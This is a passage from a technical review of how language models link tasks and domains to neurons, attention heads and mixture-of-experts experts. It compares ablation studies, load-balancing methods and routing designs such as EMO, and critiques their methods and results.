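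Researchers can use ablation to test a selected set of neurons by disabling the set and seeing whether the model's preference for the right answer disappears, or by disabling everything else and seeing whether the preference survives. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did both for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs, replacing disabled activations with averages. About 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token position) passed both tests almost perfectly. A very sparse set can therefore control this behaviour, even in new sentences, though these followed the same templates as the sentences used to choose the neurons.

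### Blocks that recur and neurons that differ

Li and Subramani tested whether the components selected by attribution are consistent and specific. They studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying which of two people receives an object (indirect object identification, or IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. For each task, they selected the top 10% of units on each of 1,000 inputs. The units selected for at least half of these inputs formed the task's consensus set. They then removed this set and tested the model on 200 other inputs.

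The table compares their two attribution methods. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points, while RelP changes the rules for passing the signal backwards.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

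The same heads and blocks recur from one input to the next, but removing the set for addition harms performance on science questions about as much as removing the set for science questions does. Neurons recur less, but removing the set for one domain harms that domain more than others. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

The size of the units explains much of the result for heads and blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, so the top 10% is 24 units, and 26 of the 234 are MLP blocks. Under EAP-IG, the 24 units chosen for a typical input include 20 to 24 MLP blocks, whatever the task. Two random sets of 24 blocks out of 26 would have a Jaccard index of 0.86, so high reuse and high overlap between tasks are almost unavoidable. In Llama 3.2 3B, the set for an addition problem includes all 28 MLP blocks and 42 heads. Each MLP block in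 these models contains thousands of neurons, so it is not surprising that every task needs some of them.

The heads vary more between tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, each consensus set has roughly 30 to 45 heads, but only three heads belong to all six sets. One of the three mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to digits in addition problems, truth values in Boolean logic and names in IOI, so it seems to pick out whatever the task is about.

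Li and Subramani also used a stricter version of the sets and removed only the units that were in one task's set but not in another's. For most tasks, removing these units hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception. It lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%. Arithmetic may therefore depend on some heads or blocks that the other tasks need much less.

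Comparisons with random sets may also overstate the causal importance of the consensus sets of heads and blocks. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, the consensus set contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for a random set that should contain equally many. Ablating a random set made up mostly of heads would probably do less damage, which would exaggerate the importance of the consensus set. The specificity gap does not have this problem, because it involves no random set.

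Whole heads and blocks can matter more for some tasks than for others. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads and blocks that a model uses to grade texts, both when it gives a rating from 1 to 5 and when it answers yes or no. Removing them made the models' ratings collapse. In Qwen2.5-7B, it also lowered accuracy on questions about clinical knowledge from 78% to 48%, but removing equally many random heads and blocks lowered it to 20%. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell from 79% to 18% when the grading components were removed, and to 56% when a random set was removed. The random sets could include blocks from any layer, and losing a very early block may ruin all later processing, so random sets from the same depth would make a fairer comparison.

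### The neurons that do recur

Set size alone does not explain the specificity gap for neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the consensus set for the harder ARC questions has about 170 neurons, the fewest of the six tasks. Removing them reduced accuracy on those questions by more than half. The other tasks' sets have about 2,600 neurons on average, and removing one of those sets reduced accuracy on the same questions by around 30%. So although few neurons recur, the ones that do can matter a great deal. Removing other tasks' neurons still does considerable damage, so the neurons are only partly specific.

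The 10% cutoff may partly explain the low reuse of neurons. In Gemma 2 2B it selects about 24,000 neurons per input, while Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for subject-verb agreement in a larger model. If a task mainly depends on a few hundred neurons, most of the 24,000 have scores close to zero, and noise determines which of these are selected. Reuse remained far lower for neurons than for heads and blocks when Li and Subramani selected only 1%, but that is still about 2,400 neurons.

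IOI is an exception to the specificity of neurons, since removing its consensus neurons left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found a possible reason when they repeated the experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features that IOI inputs had in common left accuracy at 100%. But removing the features selected for each input lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. The features that determine the name therefore seem to differ between sentences.

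They suggest that the common features represent the sentence template. This is plausible but doesn't fit the method well, because both prompts in a pair use the same template, so a feature that represented only the template should hardly change between them.

These features behaved much like neurons, although the autoencoder is meant to separate the concepts that share a neuron, which might be expected to make its features both consistent and specific. Average reuse was 17% for features and 9% for neurons in the same model. The average specificity gap was 28% of the original accuracy for features and 30% for neurons. The main difference was in addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The autoencoders left up to 53% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained, depending on the layer, and the experiment left that part intact, so the features may not include everything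 the tasks rely on.

### Two methods, two pathways

For the same task and model, EAP-IG and RelP selected sets of heads and blocks with a Jaccard index of only 0.23. EAP-IG's sets for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the selected set more than changing the task did. Whether addition and science questions appear to share a pathway could depend on which method is used.

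Part of the 0.56 comes from the MLP blocks that EAP-IG selects for every task. For neurons, the two methods' sets for the same task had an overlap index of 0.16, while sets for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for the two ARC tasks. Neuron sets therefore reflect the task more than the method, even though the two methods select mostly different neurons. The specificity gap is similar for both methods, which suggests that several different selections can capture part of what a task requires.

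The prompts also determine what attribution can find. For the multiple-choice tasks, the alternative prompt repeats the question with the answers reordered. A neuron that helps recall a scientific fact may behave the same way in both prompts and score close to zero, while neurons that help match the right answer to its letter score highly. The ARC sets may therefore reflect letter matching more than scientific knowledge. That may be why, under RelP, the heads and blocks for ARC overlap strongly with those for the colour questions, which have the same format.

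### Tasks that need the same kind of reasoning

Han and colleagues compared 46 tasks in four domains based on human brain networks: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). A physical task might be to judge whether an object floats or sinks, and a social one to judge how someone feels after losing a competition. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they summed each neuron's scores over all of a task's examples and kept the top 0.1%, or about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons.

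The average Jaccard index is 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which means that two tasks share roughly 23% and 6% of their neurons, respectively. The domains are therefore distinguishable, although even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different neurons. The domains are not fully separate, because the 3.0% overlap between them is far above the chance level of 0.05%. The sets are concentrated in the middle and late layers, which raises the chance level somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the overlap.

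The most important neurons are also the most domain-specific. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between domains was 5.4 for the top 0.05% of neurons and 1.4 for the top 5%.

For the ablation, Han and colleagues disturbed the neurons selected for one task while the model worked on another. Disturbing neurons from a task in the same domain lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on average, compared with 2.5 points for neurons from a different domain. A per-model breakdown gives slightly different averages, 23.5 and 2.7 points.

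| Domain of the disturbed neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 task combinations within a domain, so it largely determines the average of 25.9. When each domain has equal weight, the losses are 19.1 and 2.4 points. The difference remains large, but it is not statistically significant for social reasoning. Many of the formal tasks are also close variants of each other, such as two-number and three-number sums.

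Language is the most clearly separated domain. Switching off language neurons hardly affects the other domains, and switching off the other domains' neurons lowers accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. Han and colleagues also looked at how Qwen2.5-32B wrote about a rubber band that had aged in a hot car. The model got the physics right but made grammatical errors when its language neurons were switched off, and it wrote grammatically but reached wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were switched off. This is a single example, and they switched off the top 5% of neurons because the effect of a smaller set would have been harder to see.

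The ablation gave each disturbed neuron the value it would have had on the alternative version of the problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 to 6.2 points, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 3.7. Losses across domains also fell, to about one point or less, so they were still smaller than losses within a domain. But the model can evidently often answer correctly without these neurons, even though false information in them misleads it.

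### Similar prompts or similar computations?

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings. Neurons that merely responded to these words would form the same groups even if the model did no physical or social reasoning.

Han and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways: by the words they share (TF-IDF), by general word vectors (GloVe), by a model trained to compare the meanings of sentences (SBERT), and by the vectors that Qwen2.5-32B assigns to tokens before its first layer. They sorted the tasks into four groups separately by each kind of similarity and by neuron overlap. The adjusted Rand index measures how well each grouping matches the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

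| Basis for grouping | Match with the four domains | Domain effect after accounting for similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | – |
| SBERT | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GloVe | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| TF-IDF | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen token vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The last column comes from a regression over all 1,035 pairs of tasks. It shows how much more neuron overlap, in standard deviations, two tasks have when they belong to the same domain than when they belong to different domains but have equally similar prompts. The effect remained statistically significant for all four measures. Word choice therefore cannot explain the groups, which suggests that they reflect the computation a task requires rather than its content. For example, "132 − 129 =" and the same kind of problem written out in English have almost no tokens in common, but Han and colleagues report that such tasks use the same neurons.

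The effect is much smaller with SBERT, the best of the four at measuring meaning, so a better measure might reduce it further. The similarity measures also cover only the prompts, not the answers. Arithmetic answers are all numbers, so neurons that help the model write numbers would count as overlap between arithmetic tasks. Format is also a concern because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Comparing physical and social problems that share a template and answer words would test this.

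As another check, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2 small, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but failed in the other three domains, usually preferring the same answer for both prompts of a pair. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate formal, physical and social reasoning. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the groups depend on a model being able to solve the tasks. The comparison rules out that the datasets and the method alone produce the groups. It is weaker evidence against an effect of content, because attribution can detect little when a model treats both prompts alike, and because GPT-2 represents the content of sentences less well than the larger models.

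### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Li and Subramani conclude that neither neurons nor heads and blocks are both consistent and specific, while Han and colleagues conclude that language models are modular. Much of this conflict comes from comparing different units. Han and colleagues studied only neurons, so their results can't contradict Li and Subramani's finding that heads and blocks lack specificity. For neurons, both studies find that unrelated tasks use largely different sets.

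Averaging explains another part of the difference between the two studies. Han and colleagues add up scores over all the examples of a task, so they do not measure how often a neuron recurs from one input to the next. If each input used a small, varying part of a stable pool of neurons, Han and colleagues would find clear domains and the other study would find low reuse.

The choice of test tasks also affects what an ablation measures. Li and Subramani remove a task's own neurons and test the same task, which measures how specific the neurons are to that task, whereas Han and colleagues test only other tasks, which measures how specific the neurons are to a domain. Of Li and Subramani's six tasks, only the two ARC sets are closely related. The neurons for these two sets had a Jaccard index of 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair exceeded 0.19, which agrees with Han and colleagues' findings.

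Li and Subramani add up scores over the whole prompt, while Han and colleagues score only the last token. In "The keys on the table", a neuron that detects the plural at "keys" would count only in the first case. Last-token scores may therefore favour neurons that prepare the answer, and these could be more alike within a domain than the neurons that process the problem.

Model size is still a possible explanation, since the largest model in one study has 4 billion parameters and the smallest in the other has 24 billion. Li and Subramani mention that larger models might have room for pathways that are both stable and distinct. Testing this would require measuring reuse between single inputs in the larger models. Repeating the study of the four domains with RelP would also help, because Han and colleagues used only one attribution method, and Li and Subramani found that methods disagree about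 most neurons. It is also unclear what the neurons shared between domains do. They may be general-purpose neurons or serve unrelated features in superposition.

Neither study compares subjects such as medicine and law. The four domains differ in the kind of reasoning they require, and a legal question can require both formal and social reasoning. The results suggest that two medical problems would share neurons to the extent that they require the same kinds of reasoning, but this is an inference.

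### Different prompts for the same task

If the required computation determines the pathway, the pathway should stay the same when a person asks for that computation differently. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that describe a task, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that only give examples, such as a list of countries and their capitals. They looked for attention heads whose output, when converted into words, describes the task. For antonyms, such heads produce words like "opposite".

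In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt across 17 simple tasks. The model often used other heads for unrelated tasks. To test what the heads do, Yang and colleagues copied the heads' average activations into prompts that contained only a word such as "Japan". This helped the model perform the task, whichever kind of prompt the activations came from. Activations from a related task did not have the same effect.

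This supports a link between pathways and tasks, but some of that link comes from how the heads were selected. A head counts for the antonym task only if its output includes words about antonyms, so tasks with unrelated descriptions will tend to have different heads. Yang and colleagues also mention earlier work on *function vectors*, another way for a model to represent a task. That work found mostly different heads for instructions and examples. A task may therefore have some heads that depend on the type of prompt and others that don't.

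The same head can also do different things for different tasks. One head produces words related to cities when the task is to name a capital, and words related to companies when the task is to name a product's manufacturer. Someone counting shared heads would treat these two uses as the same pathway.

### Culture, language and single concepts

A culture and its language usually occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them a neuron responds to. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used Wikipedia text in six languages to find neurons that are active much more often for some languages than for others. They then repeated the search with texts from six cultures, including proverbs, survey statements and literature. Across four models, an average of 56.7% of the neurons selected for a culture were not selected for its language.

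Zeroing the neurons found for a culture made the model worse mainly at predicting that culture's text, while zeroing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. The ablation matters because the search selects neurons that are active for few cultures, so it would find seemingly specific neurons even if they had no effect on the model's output.

The remaining neurons may still depend on language. A neuron that narrowly missed the cutoff for German would count as purely cultural. The German proverbs and survey statements also differ in style from German Wikipedia articles, so some of these neurons could respond to informal German. English texts about German culture would better separate the effects of culture and language.

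In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) worked with still smaller units of meaning. They linked sparse-autoencoder features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their activations rose and fell together over the tokens of a prompt. Removing features that are active in many contexts left small groups, which they call modules. The most important module for China was the same whether the prompt asked about China's capital or its currency.

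They then switched off the module for one country and amplified the module for another. In 96% of cases the model answered for the amplified country, for example giving Nigeria's language when asked for China's. Changing the module for the relation, for example from capital to currency, worked in 93% of cases, and changing both modules worked in 90%. A pathway can thus consist of parts that recur in different combinations. Two questions about China share one part, and two questions about capitals share another, so neither topic has a complete pathway that only it uses.

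Switching off the modules for countries and their properties left the model's accuracy at 100% on verb tasks and 93% on word translation. The modules for verbs were less specific. Without them, accuracy fell to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb problems. The selection again favours specific modules, because Deng and colleagues had removed the features that are active in many contexts. They also chose the modules partly by hand and tested only 10 countries, 11 words and 8 verbs.

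### A medical ablation without a comparison

Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, recorded which neurons were active while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models processed medical articles. They then set different proportions of these neurons to zero and gave the models medical tests. Performance fell by 20% on average when they zeroed the top 1%, by 62.6% when they zeroed the top 5%, and by 93% when they zeroed all of them.

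These losses show that the models need the neurons for medical questions, but not that the neurons are specific to medicine. Ablating keystone neurons, which a model needs on every benchmark, could produce the same result. Zhou and colleagues' ablation of domain neurons in MoE models has the same limitation, although it does include a random control.

Testing the same models on law would show whether the loss is specific to medicine. If legal scores fell less, medical performance might still just be easier to damage, so researchers would also need to remove the neurons found with legal articles and check that this harms law more than medicine.

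## Training experiments that strengthen or weaken the link

Recordings and ablations use models that are already trained, so they cannot show why the link between domains and pathways is stronger in one model than in another. For example, OLMoE has clearer domain preferences than Mixtral, but the two differ in their data, size and number of experts. To isolate a cause, researchers train models that differ in only one respect and compare them. Most of these experiments change how the router spreads tokens over experts.

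### Two ways to balance the load

Ahrac and colleagues trained two MoE models of about 1 billion parameters from the same starting weights, on about 50 billion tokens each. Both have 64 routed experts per layer and use 6 per token. One model had an auxiliary load-balancing loss. The other added a bias to each expert's score. The bias rises when the expert gets too few tokens and falls when it gets too many. It affects which experts are selected but sends no gradient to the router.

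Unlike the prediction loss, the auxiliary loss also pushes the router rows of unselected experts along every token's hidden state, so all rows can absorb whatever the hidden states have in common. Ahrac and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the rows of different experts:

| Layer | Auxiliary loss | Bias only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

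They conclude that the auxiliary loss breaks router-expert alignment and reduces specialization. The similarities alone don't show this. For example, the router rows (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but the shared 3 adds the same amount to both experts' scores, so the choice between them depends only on the second coordinate, where the rows have opposite signs. Rows can therefore become much more similar without any change in routing. Measuring the similarity after subtracting the average row would show whether the differences between experts also shrank.

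There are two further reasons for doubt. OLMoE was also trained with an auxiliary loss of this kind, yet its routers and experts are still aligned. In the experiment, the model with the auxiliary loss also had a second extra term to keep router scores small, so the two runs differ in slightly more than the balancing rule. The experiment is good evidence that the auxiliary loss changes the router's weights, but it did not compare how the two models route different domains.

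### A router that only remembers averages

If a router row mainly summarises the tokens its expert has processed, a plain average of those tokens should work almost as well. Ahrac and colleagues tested this with a router that has no learned weights. Each expert $e$ has a centroid $c_e$, a running average of the hidden states it receives:

$$c_e \leftarrow 0.99\,c_e + 0.01\,\bar{x}_e,$$

where $\bar{x}_e$ is the average hidden state of the tokens that the router has just sent to the expert. The router picks the six experts whose centroids have the highest cosine similarity to the token, after adding a balancing bias.

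The centroid router's predictions were slightly worse. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, was 15.40 on the training data, 2.6% higher than the 15.01 of the learned router with bias-only balancing. On two other collections of text, it was about 3% higher. The centroid router balanced the load best. Its busiest expert received 3.7% more tokens than the average expert, compared with 8.4% for the learned router with a bias and 53% for the one with the auxiliary loss.

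The extra error was larger for unusual tokens. Loss was clearly higher than with the learned router for the rarest tenth of tokens, but the gap vanished for the most frequent ones. The gap was also 2.7 times as large for tokens whose sixth- and seventh-ranked experts were almost tied as for tokens with a clear choice. An average represents typical tokens well, but not tokens between two clusters.

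The experiment shows that a model can learn to work with a router that relies only on similarity to earlier inputs. It doesn't show how much of the learned router's benefit this recovers, because it didn't include a run with a fixed random router. The centroids would recover nearly all of the benefit if random routing raised perplexity to 20, but little if it raised perplexity only to 15.5. The centroids also may not correspond to subjects, since tokens can cluster by vocabulary or grammar.

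### Why small batches scatter a domain

A balancing rule has to measure how evenly the model uses its experts over some amount of text. The usual auxiliary loss is

$$L_{\text{bal}} = E\sum_{e=1}^{E} f_e\,P_e,$$

where $E$ is the number of experts, $f_e$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $e$, and $P_e$ is the average probability that the router gives to it.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses one per token. The router splits code evenly between experts 1 and 2 and prose evenly between experts 3 and 4, giving each chosen expert probability 1. For a batch of only code or only prose, the loss is $4(\tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2$. For a batch with equal amounts of both, every $f_e$ and $P_e$ is ¼ and the loss is 1, the value for perfectly even use. The loss therefore penalises the separation of code and prose when computed on small single-domain batches, but not on a large mixed batch.

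Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, give a decomposition that makes the effect precise. Let $p_t$ be the router's probabilities for token $t$, $\bar p_d$ their average over domain $d$, and $\bar p$ their average over all text. If $w_d$ is the domain's share of the tokens and $H$ is entropy, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p_t)}}_{\text{total variety}} = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \sum_d w_d H(\bar p_d)}_{\text{between domains}} + \underbrace{\sum_d w_d H(\bar p_d) - \overline{H(p_t)}}_{\text{within domains}}.$$

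In the example, the total is 2 bits, with 1 bit between the domains and 1 bit within them. Balancing over one domain at a time would make code and prose each use all four experts evenly. The total would still be 2 bits, but all of it would lie within the domains, so expert use would no longer distinguish code from prose. Balancing over all text fixes only the total, not how it is split between and within domains.

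This matters because developers spread each training batch over many processors. Common training software computes the loss separately on each processor, which may hold only a few sequences, often from a single source. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared this method with one that first combines the expert counts from all processors. They also ran a control that used only as many tokens as one processor holds, but drew them at random from the whole batch. The table gives the results for a 3.4-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens.

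| Text used to measure balance | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sequences | 41.6% | 8.167 |
| 512 sequences | 43.5% | 8.038 |
| Random tokens from all 512, as many as in 4 sequences | 43.4% | 8.041 |

The control did almost as well as the full batch, so the benefit comes from the variety of the text and not from the number of tokens. Weakening the small-batch loss to a half or an eighth of its strength hardly helped. When a bias replaced the loss, perplexity was still higher if the bias depended on 4 sequences (8.521) than if it depended on 512 (8.080). The text over which a model has to balance its experts therefore mattered more than whether it used a loss or a bias.

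The coupling between domains and experts also changed. With small-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, and the model used experts about equally for English literature. With large-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. The model often selected many of the same experts for three kinds of Chinese text, and these hardly overlapped with the experts it often selected for code.

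Qiu and colleagues suggest that small-batch balancing explains why most early MoE models seemed to sort inputs by token rather than by domain. It can't be the whole explanation, because OLMoE also used small-batch balancing and still developed domain preferences. Qiu and colleagues also measured specialization only by how often the router sent tokens to each expert. They did not remove the experts used most for a domain to test whether performance fell most on that domain, so the better scores and the clearer domain preferences could have different causes.

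### One pool of experts per document

A stronger intervention makes the tokens of a document share experts. *EMO* describes a model of the same name, with 14 billion parameters, of which it uses 1 billion per token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. In training, the router processes a document in three steps:

1. It averages its probabilities over all tokens of the document.
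2. It keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
3. It selects each token's experts from this pool only.

The pool size $d$ is chosen at random for each document, from 8 to 127. The average pool therefore contains about half of the experts, so the restriction is mild for many documents. An earlier version with a fixed pool of 32 worked well with 32 experts but worse with other numbers. The developers also had to balance the load over large batches. Balancing over small batches made training unstable, because it spread each document's tokens across more experts while the pool restricted them to fewer.

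The researchers trained EMO and a standard MoE with the same architecture on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. For each MMLU domain, such as mathematics or history, they used a few sample questions to rank the experts and deleted all but the highest-ranked. They also tried a less expensive method, which trained a standard model for 1 trillion tokens and introduced the pools only in the final phase.

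| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | Pools in final phase only, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

EMO kept 92% of its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing when it used a quarter of its experts, and 84% when it used an eighth. The standard MoE lost about 10 percentage points with a quarter of its experts and 15 with an eighth. It scored 42.4% on MMLU with all its experts, so a 15-point loss there would leave it at about 27%, barely better than guessing.

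The training rule makes tokens within one document share experts, but it doesn't require two medical documents to use the same pool. Sharing between documents on the same topic emerged without labels. The developers compared average expert use across 24 topics of web text. Most pairs of topics had a cosine similarity above 0.6 in the standard MoE and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. When they grouped tokens by their routing, the standard model's groups consisted of prepositions, proper names or definite articles, while EMO's had themes such as health, news reporting and US politics.

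Some of this contrast follows directly from the rule, because words in one document must share a pool and so tend to fall into one group. The subset results are stronger evidence. With randomly chosen experts, accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing, so the choice of experts matters. On specific subjects, small subsets of an EMO model trained on less data matched or beat small models trained from scratch, but they did worse than those models on the catch-all category "other". This pattern would be expected if the subsets hold abilities for particular domains. Testing the mathematics experts on history questions, and the history experts on mathematics, would measure the specificity directly.

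### Training with domain labels

Developers can also impose coupling by grouping the training data in advance. According to *EMO*, the methods FlexOlmo and BTX (Branch-Train-MiX) train separate experts on predefined domains, such as mathematics and code, and then merge them into one MoE model. Because each expert's domain is chosen for it, such a model reveals little about whether domains would separate by themselves. *EMO* objects that domain labels are hard to obtain for all training text, can be ambiguous, and fix the domains before anyone knows what the model will be used for. It argues that predefined domains limit overall performance, but its main comparisons are with standard and dense models, not with FlexOlmo or BTX.

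Li, Chen and colleagues use labels more loosely. All experts remain available to all text, but an extra loss rewards the router for treating domains differently. For every pair of domains in a batch, it compares their average routing probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$, which is zero for identical distributions. The loss is the average of

$$-\log D_{\text{JS}}(\bar p_d,\, \bar p_{d'})$$

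over all pairs. Because of the logarithm, the pairs whose routing is most alike get the strongest push apart.

One study trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text. One version of the training used those three categories as labels. Another used 49 labels, 24 for topics in English, 24 for topics in Chinese and one for mathematics.

| Model size | Standard | 3 labels | 49 labels |
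|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 35.6% | 36.3% | 36.7% |
| 8 billion | 35.1% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| 3 billion | 34.1% | 34.0% | 34.9% |

The scores are averages over seven multiple-choice tests. The 49-label version did best at every size, but the gains are small. In the largest model, half the gain came from one test, the harder ARC science questions, and the MMLU score did not change. More runs with different starting weights would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

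To test specialization, Li and colleagues shuffled the rows of one layer's router at a time, which sends tokens to the wrong experts. This usually harmed the models trained with the extra loss more than the standard model, most of all in one early layer of the 49-label model, so their experts are harder to exchange. But experts that specialized in verbs or nouns would also be hard to exchange, so the test does not show that the experts differ by domain. Maps of expert use do show less overlap between domains, but the extra loss directly rewards this.

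The labels also determine what kind of coupling the model learns. Health text in English and health text in Chinese count as separate domains, so the loss rewards the model for using different experts for them. Chen and colleagues found that translations share experts in the middle layers of a Qwen model, and the loss could reduce such sharing.

### When the link forms

Routing patterns form early, but later training can still change them. When Qiu and colleagues switched from small-batch to large-batch balancing after 10% of training, they got only 54% of the perplexity improvement that large-batch balancing gave when used from the start. Switching halfway gave 33%. Switching from large-batch to small-batch balancing halfway removed almost all of the improvement. Routing was more flexible in EMO's lower-compute recipe. Its final phase added only 5% to the training, but the model lost 3.5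 points on MMLU when using a quarter of its experts, compared with roughly 10 points for a standard MoE.

Saved checkpoints show how the link develops during training without intervention. Zhang and colleagues trained T5 and the MoE model Switch Transformer from scratch and ranked neurons and experts by how well each predicted the answers to their yes-or-no problems. The rank correlation between successive checkpoints reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts and about 75% for neurons. An expert's score averages over many neurons, which would make it steadier, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because randomly formed groups of neurons also settled more slowly than the experts.

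Zhou and colleagues found a similar contrast in newer MoE models. They ranked neurons by their contribution to each domain, added up the contributions within each expert, and compared the rankings across checkpoints. They also used post-training checkpoints from Instella, a fully open model.

| Checkpoints compared | Neurons | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, neighbouring in pre-training | 0.939 | 0.990 |
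| OpenMoE, neighbouring in pre-training | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| OLMoE, first and last in pre-training | 0.337 | 0.433 |
| OpenMoE, first and last in pre-training | 0.450 | 0.526 |
| OLMoE, before and after fine-tuning | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Instella, before and after fine-tuning | 0.853 | 0.915 |

(The first-to-last values are means and the others are medians.) Experts change less than neurons at each step, but their small changes also add up. By the end of pre-training, the expert ranking is very different from the first one recorded, so the claim that experts settle early holds only for comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints.

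The median correlation for neurons over all post-training steps was 0.997 to 0.998, but the steps differed. The first step, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reordered Instella's neurons about as much as a typical interval did in OpenMoE's pre-training, while the later steps left the ranking nearly unchanged. OLMoE's pre-training checkpoints are about 150 billion tokens apart on average, and post-training stages usually involve much less text, so their changes should be smaller.

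OLMoE kept domains about equally distinct during pre-training, even as the neurons it used for each domain changed. After 20 billion tokens, or 0.4% of pre-training, two samples from the same domain already shared 70.5% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 20.8%. The gap stayed between 48 and 50 percentage points for the rest of pre-training.

The earliest checkpoint is too late to show how this gap arose. Even a randomly initialized router sends similar hidden states to similar experts, so some of the gap may exist before any training. Measuring the overlap at step zero would show how much of the gap was there from the start.

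Li and Subramani tracked how often the same components recur between individual inputs of a task in OLMo-2-1B, a dense model. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of pre-training. This need not conflict with the steady gap in OLMoE, which comes from averages over 64 documents, because each input may come to use a more specific subset of a stable pool of components. OLMo-2-1B also performed at about chance on the tasks for most of its training, so the early peak may reflect a general response to the prompts rather than a shared way of solving the tasks.

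Router-expert alignment follows a similar course. In OLMoE, Ahrac and colleagues found a positive correlation between router scores and expert pre-activations at the first checkpoint they examined, after 5,000 steps. The correlation declined after 20,000 steps but remained positive until the end of training. Their own model also showed an early rise and a partial decline.

### By-product, choice or cost

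Some coupling is a by-product of ordinary training. In OLMoE, different domains used distinct neurons almost from the start, although the training objective contains no domain labels and the balancing rule discourages separate experts. How far this separation extends to whole experts depends largely on design choices, because both the balancing batch and EMO's document pools changed it substantially.

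The drawbacks of a stronger link depend on how developers produce it. Large-batch balancing strengthens the link by removing a restriction, and it improved predictions at all three model sizes that Qiu and colleagues tried. However, each training step for their largest model took 5.8% longer, mainly because some processors had more work than others at any given moment. Adding back a very weak small-batch loss reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and lost little of the improvement.

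EMO adds a restriction, and its developers report that the full model matches a standard MoE. Their scores suggest a small loss:

| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores lower on everything except MMLU. A separate pair of models trained on 130 billion tokens showed the same pattern, so the differences are probably not just noise. Losing up to two points may be worthwhile for someone who wants to run only the medical experts on a small machine, but someone who always runs the full model gets no benefit from EMO on these tests.

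## Comparisons across architectures and model sizes

Most measurements of coupling come from models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, and nearly every study uses its own unit and selection rule. A difference between two models can therefore be due to the studies' methods as easily as to the models' architecture or size. The table gives overlap as a shared fraction wherever it can be calculated from the published numbers.

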